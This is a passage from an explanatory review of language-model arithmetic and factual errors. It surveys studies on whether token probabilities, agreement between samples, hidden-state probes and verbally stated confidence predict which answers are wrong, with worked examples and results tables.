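Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found more order in the same kind of task. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they report that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a generalised helix. Because a helix winds round as it rises, a position on it can reflect both a number's size and a repeating property such as its last digit. They propose that the models add by manipulating the helices for the two numbers, a method they call the "Clock" algorithm. If the models mostly use a single procedure like this, their errors should be more regular than those from a loose collection of rules. The two accounts may be compatible, because many neurons that each follow a crude rule could together carry out something close to the Clock algorithm.

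### Tests with small changes

The behavioural evidence is mostly from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are out of date. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the largest possible total. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit products right. In the 2026 tests mentioned earlier, most models could do nearly all three-digit products without written reasoning, but five-digit products were still too hard.

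Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but did very badly on larger ones. Its error record on the familiar sizes would have been useless for predicting its errors on slightly larger problems. Performance still dropped on larger problems when the model wrote out its steps, and the steps sometimes had little to do with the answer. When it correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, which was a problem size it had not trained on, its working contained at least one mistake 82.3% of the time.

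The models often got part of a wrong answer right. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits, so a model can learn to predict both without doing the full calculation. For 4,387 × 6,952, its wrong answer would still start with 3 and end with 4. A quick check of the answer's size and last digit would not catch the error.

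McCoy and colleagues kept the task the same and varied how likely the right answer was as a piece of text. They reasoned that a model trained to predict text would favour likely text even when only one answer is correct. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

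The same study tested GPT-4 on one message encoded with two ciphers. One cipher shifted each letter by 13 places, which is over 100 times more common on the internet than the other's shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded the 13-place version as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". It decoded the 12-place version as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is wrong but just as fluent.

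A model trained to reason at length can show the same pattern. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, partly because the tasks had become too easy. When every word in a list began with "i", though, o1-preview was much better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse.

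### How much depends on the numbers?

School maths problems allow a rough estimate of how irregular the errors are. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 such problems into templates and filled each template 50 times with new names and numbers, which produced 50 versions of the same 100-problem test. It ran 25 models on these tests and always took the most likely next token, so that random word choice did not affect the answers.

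Every version of a problem needs the same reasoning, but scores still varied. The gap between the best and worst scores on the 50 tests was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, and about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini from Microsoft. Scores varied somewhat when only the names changed, and more when the numbers changed.

These gaps are less alarming than they sound, because a test with only 100 questions is noisy. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, whatever the template. Its scores would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of 50 tests would beat the worst by about 18 points on average. The observed gaps are smaller because some templates are reliably easy and others reliably hard, which makes the scores steadier.

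The comparison also shows roughly how much the template explains. Variance grows with the square of the gap, so if both models were about 80% accurate, between $(12/18)^2 = 44\%$ and $(15/18)^2 = 69\%$ of the variation in correctness was between versions of the same problem. The estimate is crude because the gap between the best and worst of 50 tests is noisy, but it suggests that knowing which problem these small models were given left around half of the uncertainty about whether they would solve it.

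Stronger models varied less, and GPT-4o was about as accurate on the new versions as on the original problems. Its accuracy was less steady when the problems themselves changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that adding a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65% across the best models they tested.

### How training changes the errors

The pattern of errors can also change over time. Developers keep training and replacing their models, so a record of one version's mistakes may not apply to the next.

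Nikankin and colleagues studied how these rules changed during the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with many saved training versions. They compared the finished model, after 143,000 training steps, with versions going back to step 23,000. On average, neurons that still followed the same rules in the finished model accounted for 79% of what the rules contributed to accuracy in the earlier versions. The rest came from neurons that later stopped following those rules. The researchers did not track individual questions, but it would be surprising if the mistakes stayed the same while the rules behind them changed.

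Accuracy figures for two sizes of Llama3 show that a larger model can be worse at a particular operation. Accuracy on multiplication rose from 84% with the 8-billion-parameter model to 99% with the 70-billion-parameter model, but accuracy on integer division fell from 92% to 73%. A user who switched to the larger model but still expected the smaller one's accuracy would be 15 points underconfident about multiplication and 19 points overconfident about division. The larger model is at least as good at the other three operations, so a general impression that it is stronger would not have warned the user about division.

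A record of a model's errors can also become out of date because developers use it. If they train the model on the questions it got wrong, it will improve on those questions more than on others, and its old errors will be of little help in predicting new ones.

### What difficulty, length and rarity predict

There is a good case that errors are more predictable than these examples suggest. In the tests by Dziri and colleagues, accuracy fell steadily from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew. They also give a simple reason for this. If a calculation has $n$ independent steps and the model gets each one wrong with probability $\epsilon$, the chance that every step is right is

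$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If each step has an independent 2% chance of error, the chance of getting every step right is 82% for 10 steps and 36% for 50, so length alone would predict the error rate quite well. One study found that the calculations behind correct answers had appeared more often in the training data than those behind wrong ones. Anyone who can estimate how common an answer is can therefore also predict that the model will do worse on uncommon ones.

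All of this evidence concerns error rates for groups of questions. Predicting which answers in a group are wrong is harder. The split of the Brier score into calibration and resolution measures how much a group label helps. Half of GPT-4's ciphers might have likely messages, with 51% accuracy, and half unlikely ones, with 13%. The overall accuracy is then 32%, and the variance of the outcomes is $0.32 \times 0.68 = 0.218$. The resolution is $0.19^2 = 0.036$, so knowing the group removes 17% of the variance. The same calculation for three other results gives shares between 4% and 26%:

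| Task and model | Common case | Rare case | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher, GPT-4 | 51% | 13% | 17% |
| Reversing a list of words, GPT-4 | 97% | 53% | 26% |
| Decoding a cipher, o1-preview | 92% | 47% | 24% |
| Writing Pig Latin, GPT-4 | 42% | 23% | 4% |

The first three rows compare likely answers with unlikely ones. The last compares a common form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, with a rare form. Finer groups and combinations of features would explain more of the variation, so these shares are not upper limits. But even though accuracy differs greatly between the groups, most of the variation is within them.

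A model's errors are hardest to predict when it can do a task but not reliably. If it gets nearly all questions of some kind right, or nearly all wrong, the error rate for that kind is enough to predict how it will do on another. As models improve, the questions they answer unreliably become harder, as happened with multiplication, and people tend to use a model near the limit of what it can do.

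Difficulty, length and rarity are probably good enough to set an average confidence for each kind of question, as long as the record of past answers comes from the current model. On questions of middling difficulty, these three factors may leave roughly half or more of the variation unexplained. Much of that variation follows from how strongly particular neurons respond, so it may be predictable from the model's internal activity even when the wording of the question doesn't help.

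Errors confined to rare kinds of question are a separate problem, because they hardly affect any average. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer model only to add, and worked out its whole algorithm. Even this model did badly on one rare kind of sum. If such a case makes up one question in 1,000, a random test of 500 questions has a 61% chance of missing it, and it takes about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the questions are about whether an action is harmful, a safety margin based on a test that missed these cases would not allow for them.

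## What do a model's internal signals reveal about its errors?

What happens inside a model as it answers a question may show whether it will get the answer wrong, even when the question's wording doesn't. The model produces a probability for every token it writes, and a user can ask the same question again to see whether the answer changes. Anyone with access to the network can also read the numbers that pass between its layers. Researchers have turned each of these signals into a measure of confidence, though nobody designed them for that purpose, and compared it with answers marked right or wrong.

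### Token probabilities

The probability that a model gives to an answer $s$ to the question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i},\, x)$$

Suppose a model writes 30,498,424 without the commas, as three tokens with probabilities of 0.98, 0.75 and 0.82. Their product is 0.60, so the model's confidence is 60%, and most of the doubt is about the middle digits. Long answers get low products, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead, which gives 0.84 here when converted back to a probability. The average can help rank answers of different lengths, but it isn't the chance that the whole number is right.

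Answers in words are harder to score, because a model splits its probability between phrasings that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Multiple-choice questions avoid this, since the answer is a single letter. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that a model with 52 billion parameters was well calibrated on a wide range of such questions, provided the prompt listed the options with letters. Replacing an option with "none of the above" made its calibration much worse.

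The same study extended the idea to open questions with a measure called P(True). The model answers a question, and a second prompt shows it the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model assigns to "(A)" is its confidence. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was badly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it became reasonably calibrated, and on short answers it improved further when the prompt also showed five of the model's own attempts at the question.

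Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than at judging their own. This is a particular problem for approximation error, because a model that checks a product without writing anything down has to rely on the same network that computed it. It could make easier checks, such as the size and the last digit, but wrong products often pass them.

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested cases where the prompt determines the right token probabilities. If a bag holds 98 blue and 99 red marbles and someone draws one at random, "red" should get a probability of 99/197, or about 50%. GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. In the earlier notation, $P_n$ is about 0.50 and $Q$ is 0.997, so the approximation error is almost 50 percentage points on a calculation that needs one addition and one division.

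The prompts told the twelve chat models to match the numbers, but none came as close to the right odds as a fixed rule that gives 70% to the option with the larger number. GPT-4o-mini often favoured the colour the prompt mentioned first. These problems test odds stated in the prompt, so a model could fail them and still be calibrated about its own products. But they show that a chat model's token probabilities can be close to 100% when nothing in the question justifies it. Lovering and colleagues trace much of this to instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which made the probabilities far more concentrated.

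### Agreement between samples

Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. The simplest way to use this is called self-consistency. Ask the question $N$ times and take the share of the most common answer as the confidence:

$$c = \max_k \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[A_j = v_k]$$

Here $A_j$ is the $j$th sampled answer and $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are the different answers that came up.

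If the model answers immediately and the answer can be written only one way, sampling gives no information beyond the token probabilities. The share of runs that give 30,498,424 approaches the product of its token probabilities, which takes much less compute to calculate. Sampling becomes useful when the model writes out its working. The probability of a final answer is then a sum over every possible piece of working that leads to it. Nobody can compute that sum, but the share of samples that give the answer estimates it.

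Semantic entropy also uses sampled answers, but takes account of how the remaining ones are spread. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and use a second language model to group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. The simplest version of the measure needs only the number of answers $n_c$ in each group $c$, out of $M$ in total:

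$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c \frac{n_c}{M}\ln\frac{n_c}{M}$$

Suppose ten runs on 4,387 × 6,952 give these answers:

| Answer | Samples | Share $p$ | $-p\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,498,424 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| 30,498,324 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| 30,488,424 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, or 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they were all different. If the six correct answers came in three wordings, two of each, counting every wording separately would raise the entropy to 1.56, even though the answers would agree on the number just as often.

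Entropy can rank answers, but it has to be converted to a probability before it can be calibrated. It is also higher, indicating more uncertainty, when the minority answers differ from one another than when they agree. If the four wrong answers above were all different, the entropy would rise to 1.23. For arithmetic, a scattered minority should arguably raise less doubt about the majority answer, because random slips tend to produce different numbers, while three runs that agree on another number may have found the right one.

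Ten samples are also too few for a precise estimate. If an answer's true share is 60%, its share in ten samples has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 50 samples, the standard deviation is still 7 points.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open chat models on trivia, biomedical questions, school maths problems and other short-answer sets. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790 for telling right answers from wrong ones. P(True), a self-check, scored 0.698, barely above the 0.691 for an entropy based on the likelihood of each exact wording. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) focuses on this kind of comparison. A self-check takes an extra run of the model, so it is worth using only if it identifies errors better than the likelihoods already available from the first run.

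Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, compared perplexity, a measure based on the average token probability, with self-consistency. The results for Llama3-8B cover school maths problems (GSM8K) and factual questions that people had typed into Google (Natural Questions):

| Questions | Signal | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
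| School maths | Perplexity | 0.056 | 0.694 | 0.160 |
| School maths | Self-consistency | 0.054 | 0.891 | 0.084 |
| Factual | Perplexity | 0.548 | 0.520 | 0.523 |
| Factual | Self-consistency | 0.140 | 0.745 | 0.187 |

On school maths the two signals have almost the same ECE, but self-consistency has about half the Brier score because it separates right answers from wrong ones much better. Self-consistency also worked better on maths than on facts, and the same was true for GPT-4o, with AUROCs of 0.824 on maths and 0.693 on facts. A likely reason is that the model writes new working each time it attempts a maths problem, so a slip in one run needn't recur in the next. With only two models the comparison is suggestive at most, and factual questions are also harder to mark. Calibration was worse for both models on harder competition maths, with ECEs of 0.139 and 0.182.

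### Why next-token training can calibrate meanings

Developers train a base model only to predict the next token, so there is no obvious reason why the share of its samples with a particular meaning should match how often that meaning is correct. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, propose an explanation. They start with a function $B$ that maps each answer to its meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The probability of a meaning $k$ is the total probability of all the texts that express it:

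$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B(z) = k} P(z \mid x)$$

The model's semantic confidence is the probability of the most likely meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues estimate it from 50 samples, much as in self-consistency. They call the model semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, the most likely meaning is correct on 70% of the questions where the model's confidence is 70%.

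The argument is that a miscalibrated model could improve its training score by adjusting its confidence. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Moving a little probability away from the top meaning whenever its confidence is 70% would reduce the expected log score for the meaning from 0.696 to 0.673. Training on next-token prediction minimises the log score, so it should produce this change if the change is easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would improve its score.

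How easily a model learns to make an answer such as "Paris" less likely depends on whether it can predict its own answer. It writes one token at a time, so it has to adjust the first token before the wording is determined. It can do this if the probabilities of its possible meanings are easy to compute from the question, even if it can't identify the correct meaning. This part of the argument is less secure. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjustment is simple to represent if the model has access to those probabilities, but they have to assume that training finds every easy improvement.

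More than 650 experiments tested the theory's predictions on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer in a word or a sentence, and nearly all of them were, on two sets of maths problems and on trivia and difficult factual questions. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, though they got fewer questions right.

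The base models had to answer the maths problems immediately, and their confidence was still about right on average. This is probably the best evidence so far that confidence can match the frequency of approximation errors. But the flat model that gives 70% to everything can also be right on average, so this doesn't show that the base models could tell which of their answers were wrong.

Calibration can fail in three situations:

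- After training on rewards or preferences, the model no longer minimises the log score, so the argument doesn't apply. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, an open model. The base version and one trained further on example conversations were better calibrated than a third, which was also trained on preferences between pairs of answers and was significantly miscalibrated.
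- When the model writes out its reasoning, it usually can't predict its final answer before it starts. Base models that reasoned about maths problems were underconfident.
- On questions unlike the training text, there is no reason to expect the adjustments learned in training to be the right ones. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

The underconfidence with reasoning arises because the winning answer's share of the vote reflects how often a single run is correct, and the winning answer is correct more often than that. Suppose each run solves a problem with probability 0.6 and the wrong answers are scattered. The right answer will get about 30 of 50 votes and win almost every time, but its confidence will be only 60%.

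To test the mechanism more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five base models to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone, across three styles of answer. Calibration error was low where the add-on predicted well, and the worst cases mostly involved written reasoning. The theory therefore covers a base model's immediate answers to familiar kinds of question. Most people, however, use chat models that have had reward training, many of which reason at length before answering.

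### Hidden states

A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer of the network produces for each token. A probe is a small model that someone trains to read something from that list, such as whether the answer will be correct. The usual form is logistic regression:

$$c(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h(x) + b)}}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the hidden state. Training on marked answers sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ but does not change the language model.

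Farquhar and colleagues trained such a probe on the final hidden state to compare it with semantic entropy. Its AUROC averaged 0.687 and was lower when the training and test questions came from different sets. The comparison may understate how well probes work in general, because each question set supplied only 400 training examples, which is very few for a probe with thousands of weights.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) uses two probes to look inside the network as it works on three-digit sums such as 652 + 185. One tries to recover the answer the model is about to give, and the other tries to recover the correct answer. If both probes work and their results differ, the model is about to make a mistake. A simple linear probe had low accuracy in every layer, even for the first digit of the model's own answer. The information may still be there in another form, since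 Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models arrange numbers along a helix rather than a straight line.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in One Round*, use the path that hidden states follow from one token of an answer to the next. They expect it to be smooth when the model is confident and irregular when it isn't. One of their features is the length of each step,

$$\Delta_t = \lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert$$

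and others describe how quickly the path fluctuates and how widely its points are spread. A set of decision trees turns the 70 features into a probability that the answer is correct. The method needs only one answer, so it is much cheaper than taking ten samples.

However, Yang and colleagues took the hidden states from BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, because the internal states of GPT-4o, the model they studied, are not public. They gave BERT the question and GPT-4o's answer, and followed the path through BERT. The features can therefore reflect only the text of the answer, and not how GPT-4o arrived at it.

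Their AUROC was 0.573 for general claims, 0.460 for scientific claims and 0.543 for biographies, where guessing would score 0.5. Adding a standard numerical summary of the text's meaning raised the scores for general claims and biographies to 0.683 and 0.686, but the summary alone scored 0.682 and 0.683, so the path added almost nothing. These tests all involved factual claims. Arithmetic would probably be harder still, because BERT would have to detect an irregularity in 30,498,324 that is missing from 30,498,424.

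How well a correctness predictor transfers to new kinds of question is easier to see in an older experiment. Kadavath and colleagues gave their 52-billion-parameter model an extra output for the probability that it would answer a question correctly. They retrained the whole network for this purpose, so it is more than a probe. They trained one version on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, programming and a task of completing passages. Neither version trained on the school maths problems. These are the AUROCs:

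| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Completing passages | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| School maths | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The score of 0.928 for arithmetic is surprisingly high for a predictor trained on trivia. The predictor may have learned how hard questions are in general, which would separate easy sums from hard ones without revealing anything about the particular calculation. Kadavath and colleagues raise this concern, but they also found that each of two similar models was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so difficulty is probably not the whole explanation.

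The predictions were good for ranking but not well calibrated. On arithmetic, the version trained on trivia had a worse Brier score (0.194) than the version also trained on arithmetic (0.042). On new kinds of question, the predictions were mostly too low. These models are from 2022, so the figures may not apply to current ones, but a predictor trained without marked answers to a given kind of question has no direct way to learn how often the model gets that kind right.

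### Slips and wrong methods

If a model sometimes fails to carry a digit, its answers will vary across repeated runs, and sampling will reveal the uncertainty. But the answers will match if the model applies the same wrong method every time. Twenty identical wrong answers have a semantic entropy of zero and a self-consistency of 100%, just like twenty identical right ones. They show that the model gives this answer consistently, but they are no evidence that its method was sound. If the model gave this answer less than 86% of the time, the chance of getting it twenty times in a row would be less than 5%.

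Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed. They say it isn't meant to catch consistent mistakes, including systematic failures of reasoning. In their tests, semantic entropy beat a probe that could in principle detect both kinds of error, so they argue that arbitrary errors must have been a large part of the total.

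Even a small number of consistent errors can matter. Suppose all the runs agree on 800 of 1,000 questions, and 40 of those 800 answers are wrong. Someone who checks only the questions where the runs disagree will miss all 40, and drawing more samples won't help.

Rephrasing a question might reveal some of a model's errors, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest it as an extension of their method. For example, a model could multiply 6,952 by 4,387 and then 4,387 by 6,952. A disagreement between the two answers would reveal a fault that depends on the order of the numbers, but this check would miss a fault that gives the same wrong answer in both orders.

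Token probabilities have the same weakness when the model answers immediately, because repeated sampling then only estimates those probabilities. In the simplified account of how Claude adds 36 and 59, an estimate of 89 would lead to 85 instead of 95, and nothing in the final step would reveal the mistake. But Nikankin and colleagues found that a model's rules gave the correct answer slightly less support on the questions it got wrong. If another answer scores about as high on such a question, the probability will be split between the two and the error will be visible.

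Nakkiran and colleagues' theory gives some reason to expect the second outcome more often in base models. The log score heavily penalises full confidence in a wrong answer, so training should lower the model's confidence wherever it can recognise the kind of question on which its method fails. Confident errors would then remain mainly on rare or unfamiliar questions. Reward training may undo this reduction in confidence.

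A probe is the only one of these signals that can learn to detect a consistently wrong method, because it is trained on answers marked right or wrong by a source outside the model. If the model always fails on sums with a certain pattern of carries, and the hidden state shows that pattern, the probe can learn to give those answers low confidence. This requires marked examples of the fault, and new ones whenever further training changes the rules inside the network.

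### Missing knowledge or failed computation?

A confidence of 60% can mean that the model lacks a fact or that it couldn't finish a calculation, and these problems have different remedies. Token probability, semantic entropy and a correctness probe each produce a single number, which can't distinguish between the two. Farquhar and colleagues don't try to separate even aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

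The content of the disagreement among a model's answers may be more informative than its amount. Nan and colleagues collected ten answers to each question and asked a second model why the answers differed. When the question was who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some answers named Robert Borden and others Arthur Meighen, but both groups mentioned that the office changed hands in July. The model had the facts, but the question was ambiguous. Clarifying questions labelled as ambiguous sharply reduced uncertainty, while uncertainty mostly persisted where the label was a knowledge gap.

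The labels are ambiguity, knowledge gaps, or both, with no separate label for failed computation. A knowledge gap includes any failure to "retrieve or apply" the necessary information, so a model that has learned to multiply but drops a carry would presumably get the same label as one that has no information about a particular battle.

Their clarification test suggests that we could tell these apart by changing one thing and seeing whether the confidence changes. Kadavath and colleagues found that the predicted chance of a correct answer rose when the prompt contained a relevant source document or a useful hint for a maths problem. A document supplies missing knowledge, whereas a hint mostly saves computation. When a model is unsure of an answer, one could therefore ask the question again, once with a reference text and once with room to write out the working. If only the working helps, the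 doubt was probably computational. The test would be less clear for questions that need both, and a wrong method that gives the same confident answer every time would not trigger it.

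## What does a confidence stated in words or numbers report?

Most people who use a chatbot can't see its token probabilities or hidden states, but anyone can ask how confident it is. Researchers call the reply verbalised confidence. The model writes it token by token like any other text, so a reply of "90%" might reflect an assessment of this particular answer, or might just be a number that often follows such answers in the training text.

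### Ways of asking

The simplest prompt asks for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. A model might reply that 4,387 × 6,952 is 30,498,424 and that it is 90% confident. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared this prompt with several other formats. In one, the model gives its four best guesses with a probability for each, and the probability of the top guess counts as its confidence.

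In another format, the model chooses a phrase such as "almost certain" or "likely", which someone then has to convert into a number. Tian and colleagues based the number either on a survey of 123 people about what such phrases mean or on how often the model was right when it chose each phrase on a separate set of questions.

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) also showed the model its answer in a new conversation and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In another format, the model gives a confidence for each step of its working and the researchers multiply these, so ten steps at 95% each give about 60%. For quantities, a prompt can ask for an interval that should contain the true value with a given probability, such as 90%.

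### What the first studies found

Tian and colleagues tested the formats on ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other chat models of 2023. These are some of the results for ChatGPT on trivia and science questions:

| Source of confidence | ECE, trivia | ECE, science | Ranking, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.752 |
| One number | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.744 |
| Four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.763 |
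| Phrase, converted by survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.703 |
| Phrase, converted by past accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.674 |

On trivia, asking for one number halved the calibration error compared with sampling. On science questions it barely helped, but asking for four guesses reduced the error to about a quarter. The last column shows the average accuracy of the accepted answers as a user accepts more of them, starting with the most confident. This average hardly differs between the first three rows. Asking for four guesses therefore made the stated confidence more realistic, but not much more useful for identifying wrong answers.

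Xiong and colleagues got less encouraging results. The models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. Averaged over eight question sets, GPT-3 had an ECE of 0.52 and an AUROC of 0.51, so its confidence was almost useless. GPT-4 did better, with an ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.63.

No prompt was best for every model and task. A low expected calibration error (ECE) could also be misleading. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step about school maths problems, it got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its confidence contained no information about which answers were wrong.

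### How well do current models do?

Some recent models do about as well as a person on a short test of stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions cover physical scenarios, calculations, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

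Guessing at random with 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on the calculations.

The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so the tie with the volunteer is a little misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had given 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, and varying its confidence improved on that by 28%. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 with constant confidence, but improved on that by about half. The volunteer's confidence was more informative, perhaps because people who look something up can easily tell whether they have found the answer.

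The same models look much worse on harder questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) consists of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. Scale Labs, which publishes results for it, uses the confidence that each model states. Its measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging, then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. A table of *Humanity's Last Exam* results credited to Scale AI and dated 18 February 2026 includes these:

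| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4% | 46 points |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 points |

A constant confidence of 96% would produce Gemini's figure. Part of the error may come from the answer key, since the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. But a faulty key is unlikely to explain gaps this large across all subjects. On ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. A model's stated confidence doesn't seem to fall nearly enough when questions become very hard.

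*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, April 2025) reported significantly lower calibration errors for those two models than for their predecessors. But some newer models are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, examined 123 answers to which GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence. Its average confidence was 98.5%, which implies about two wrong answers, but 21 were wrong. Under the same conditions, Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels and was close to calibrated.

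Mathematical conjectures are a purer case of computational uncertainty, because logic usually settles whether they are true. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. They excluded 13, mostly because these were already solved or badly stated. The model's forecasts for the other 87 averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only nine, or 10.3%.

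The forecasts still helped to rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved two of the 42 problems to which it gave a 50–59% chance of success, and three of the eight to which it gave 80–89%. Nine successes are too few for a precise estimate, and some relied on the same method. The model was also forecasting whether a long search would succeed, which is a different question from whether a finished answer is right. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible way of simplifying a problem for a full proof.

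### Where in the network the number is formed

A model could work out its confidence only when someone asks for it, or it could assess its answer while writing it and retrieve that assessment later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Each prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer and a line break, followed by instructions to rate the answer. The instructions ended in a colon, after which the model wrote its confidence.

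The line break comes after the question and answer but before the request for a rating. The network processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so any assessment of the answer at the line break must have formed without the request.

Kumaran and colleagues found a direction in the hidden states that separates high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones. The stated confidence rose when they added this direction at the line break and fell when they subtracted it. The effect was strongest in layers 21–25 at the line break and in layers 30–35 at the final colon. The same changes had no effect at the token just after the line break. The order of the layers suggests that the confidence assessment forms at the line break and then moves to the colon.

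The researchers then replaced the hidden states of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, so that the network could no longer assess the answer. Confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original state at the line break, in a single layer, brought back part of the lost confidence. In a separate test, replacing the state at the line break with an average partly disrupted the ratings.

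These results could also mean that the line break stores the answer's content, which the model assesses later. To rule this out, the researchers copied the state at the line break from one question to another. A state from a low-confidence question lowered confidence in the answer to the second question, and a state from a high-confidence question raised it, even though the second question and its answer stayed the same. Copying between questions with similar confidence had much less effect.

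Finally, they used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9 and blocked paths that carry information between tokens. Blocking the paths from the question and answer to the colon changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did. Blocking the path from the line break to the colon changed it in about 21%. With the longer prompt, blocking the path from the line break had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the many tokens in between.

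The evidence that the model retrieves a stored assessment is strong for these settings, though most of the effects were partial and other mechanisms may contribute. The main pattern also appeared on maths problems, in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, and in most of the tests on a model that reasons before answering.

It is less clear what the assessment contains. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Yet the stated confidence was worse than the average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Some of the additional information must therefore be irrelevant to whether the answer is right, or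 the model must use it badly.

### When stated and internal confidence diverge

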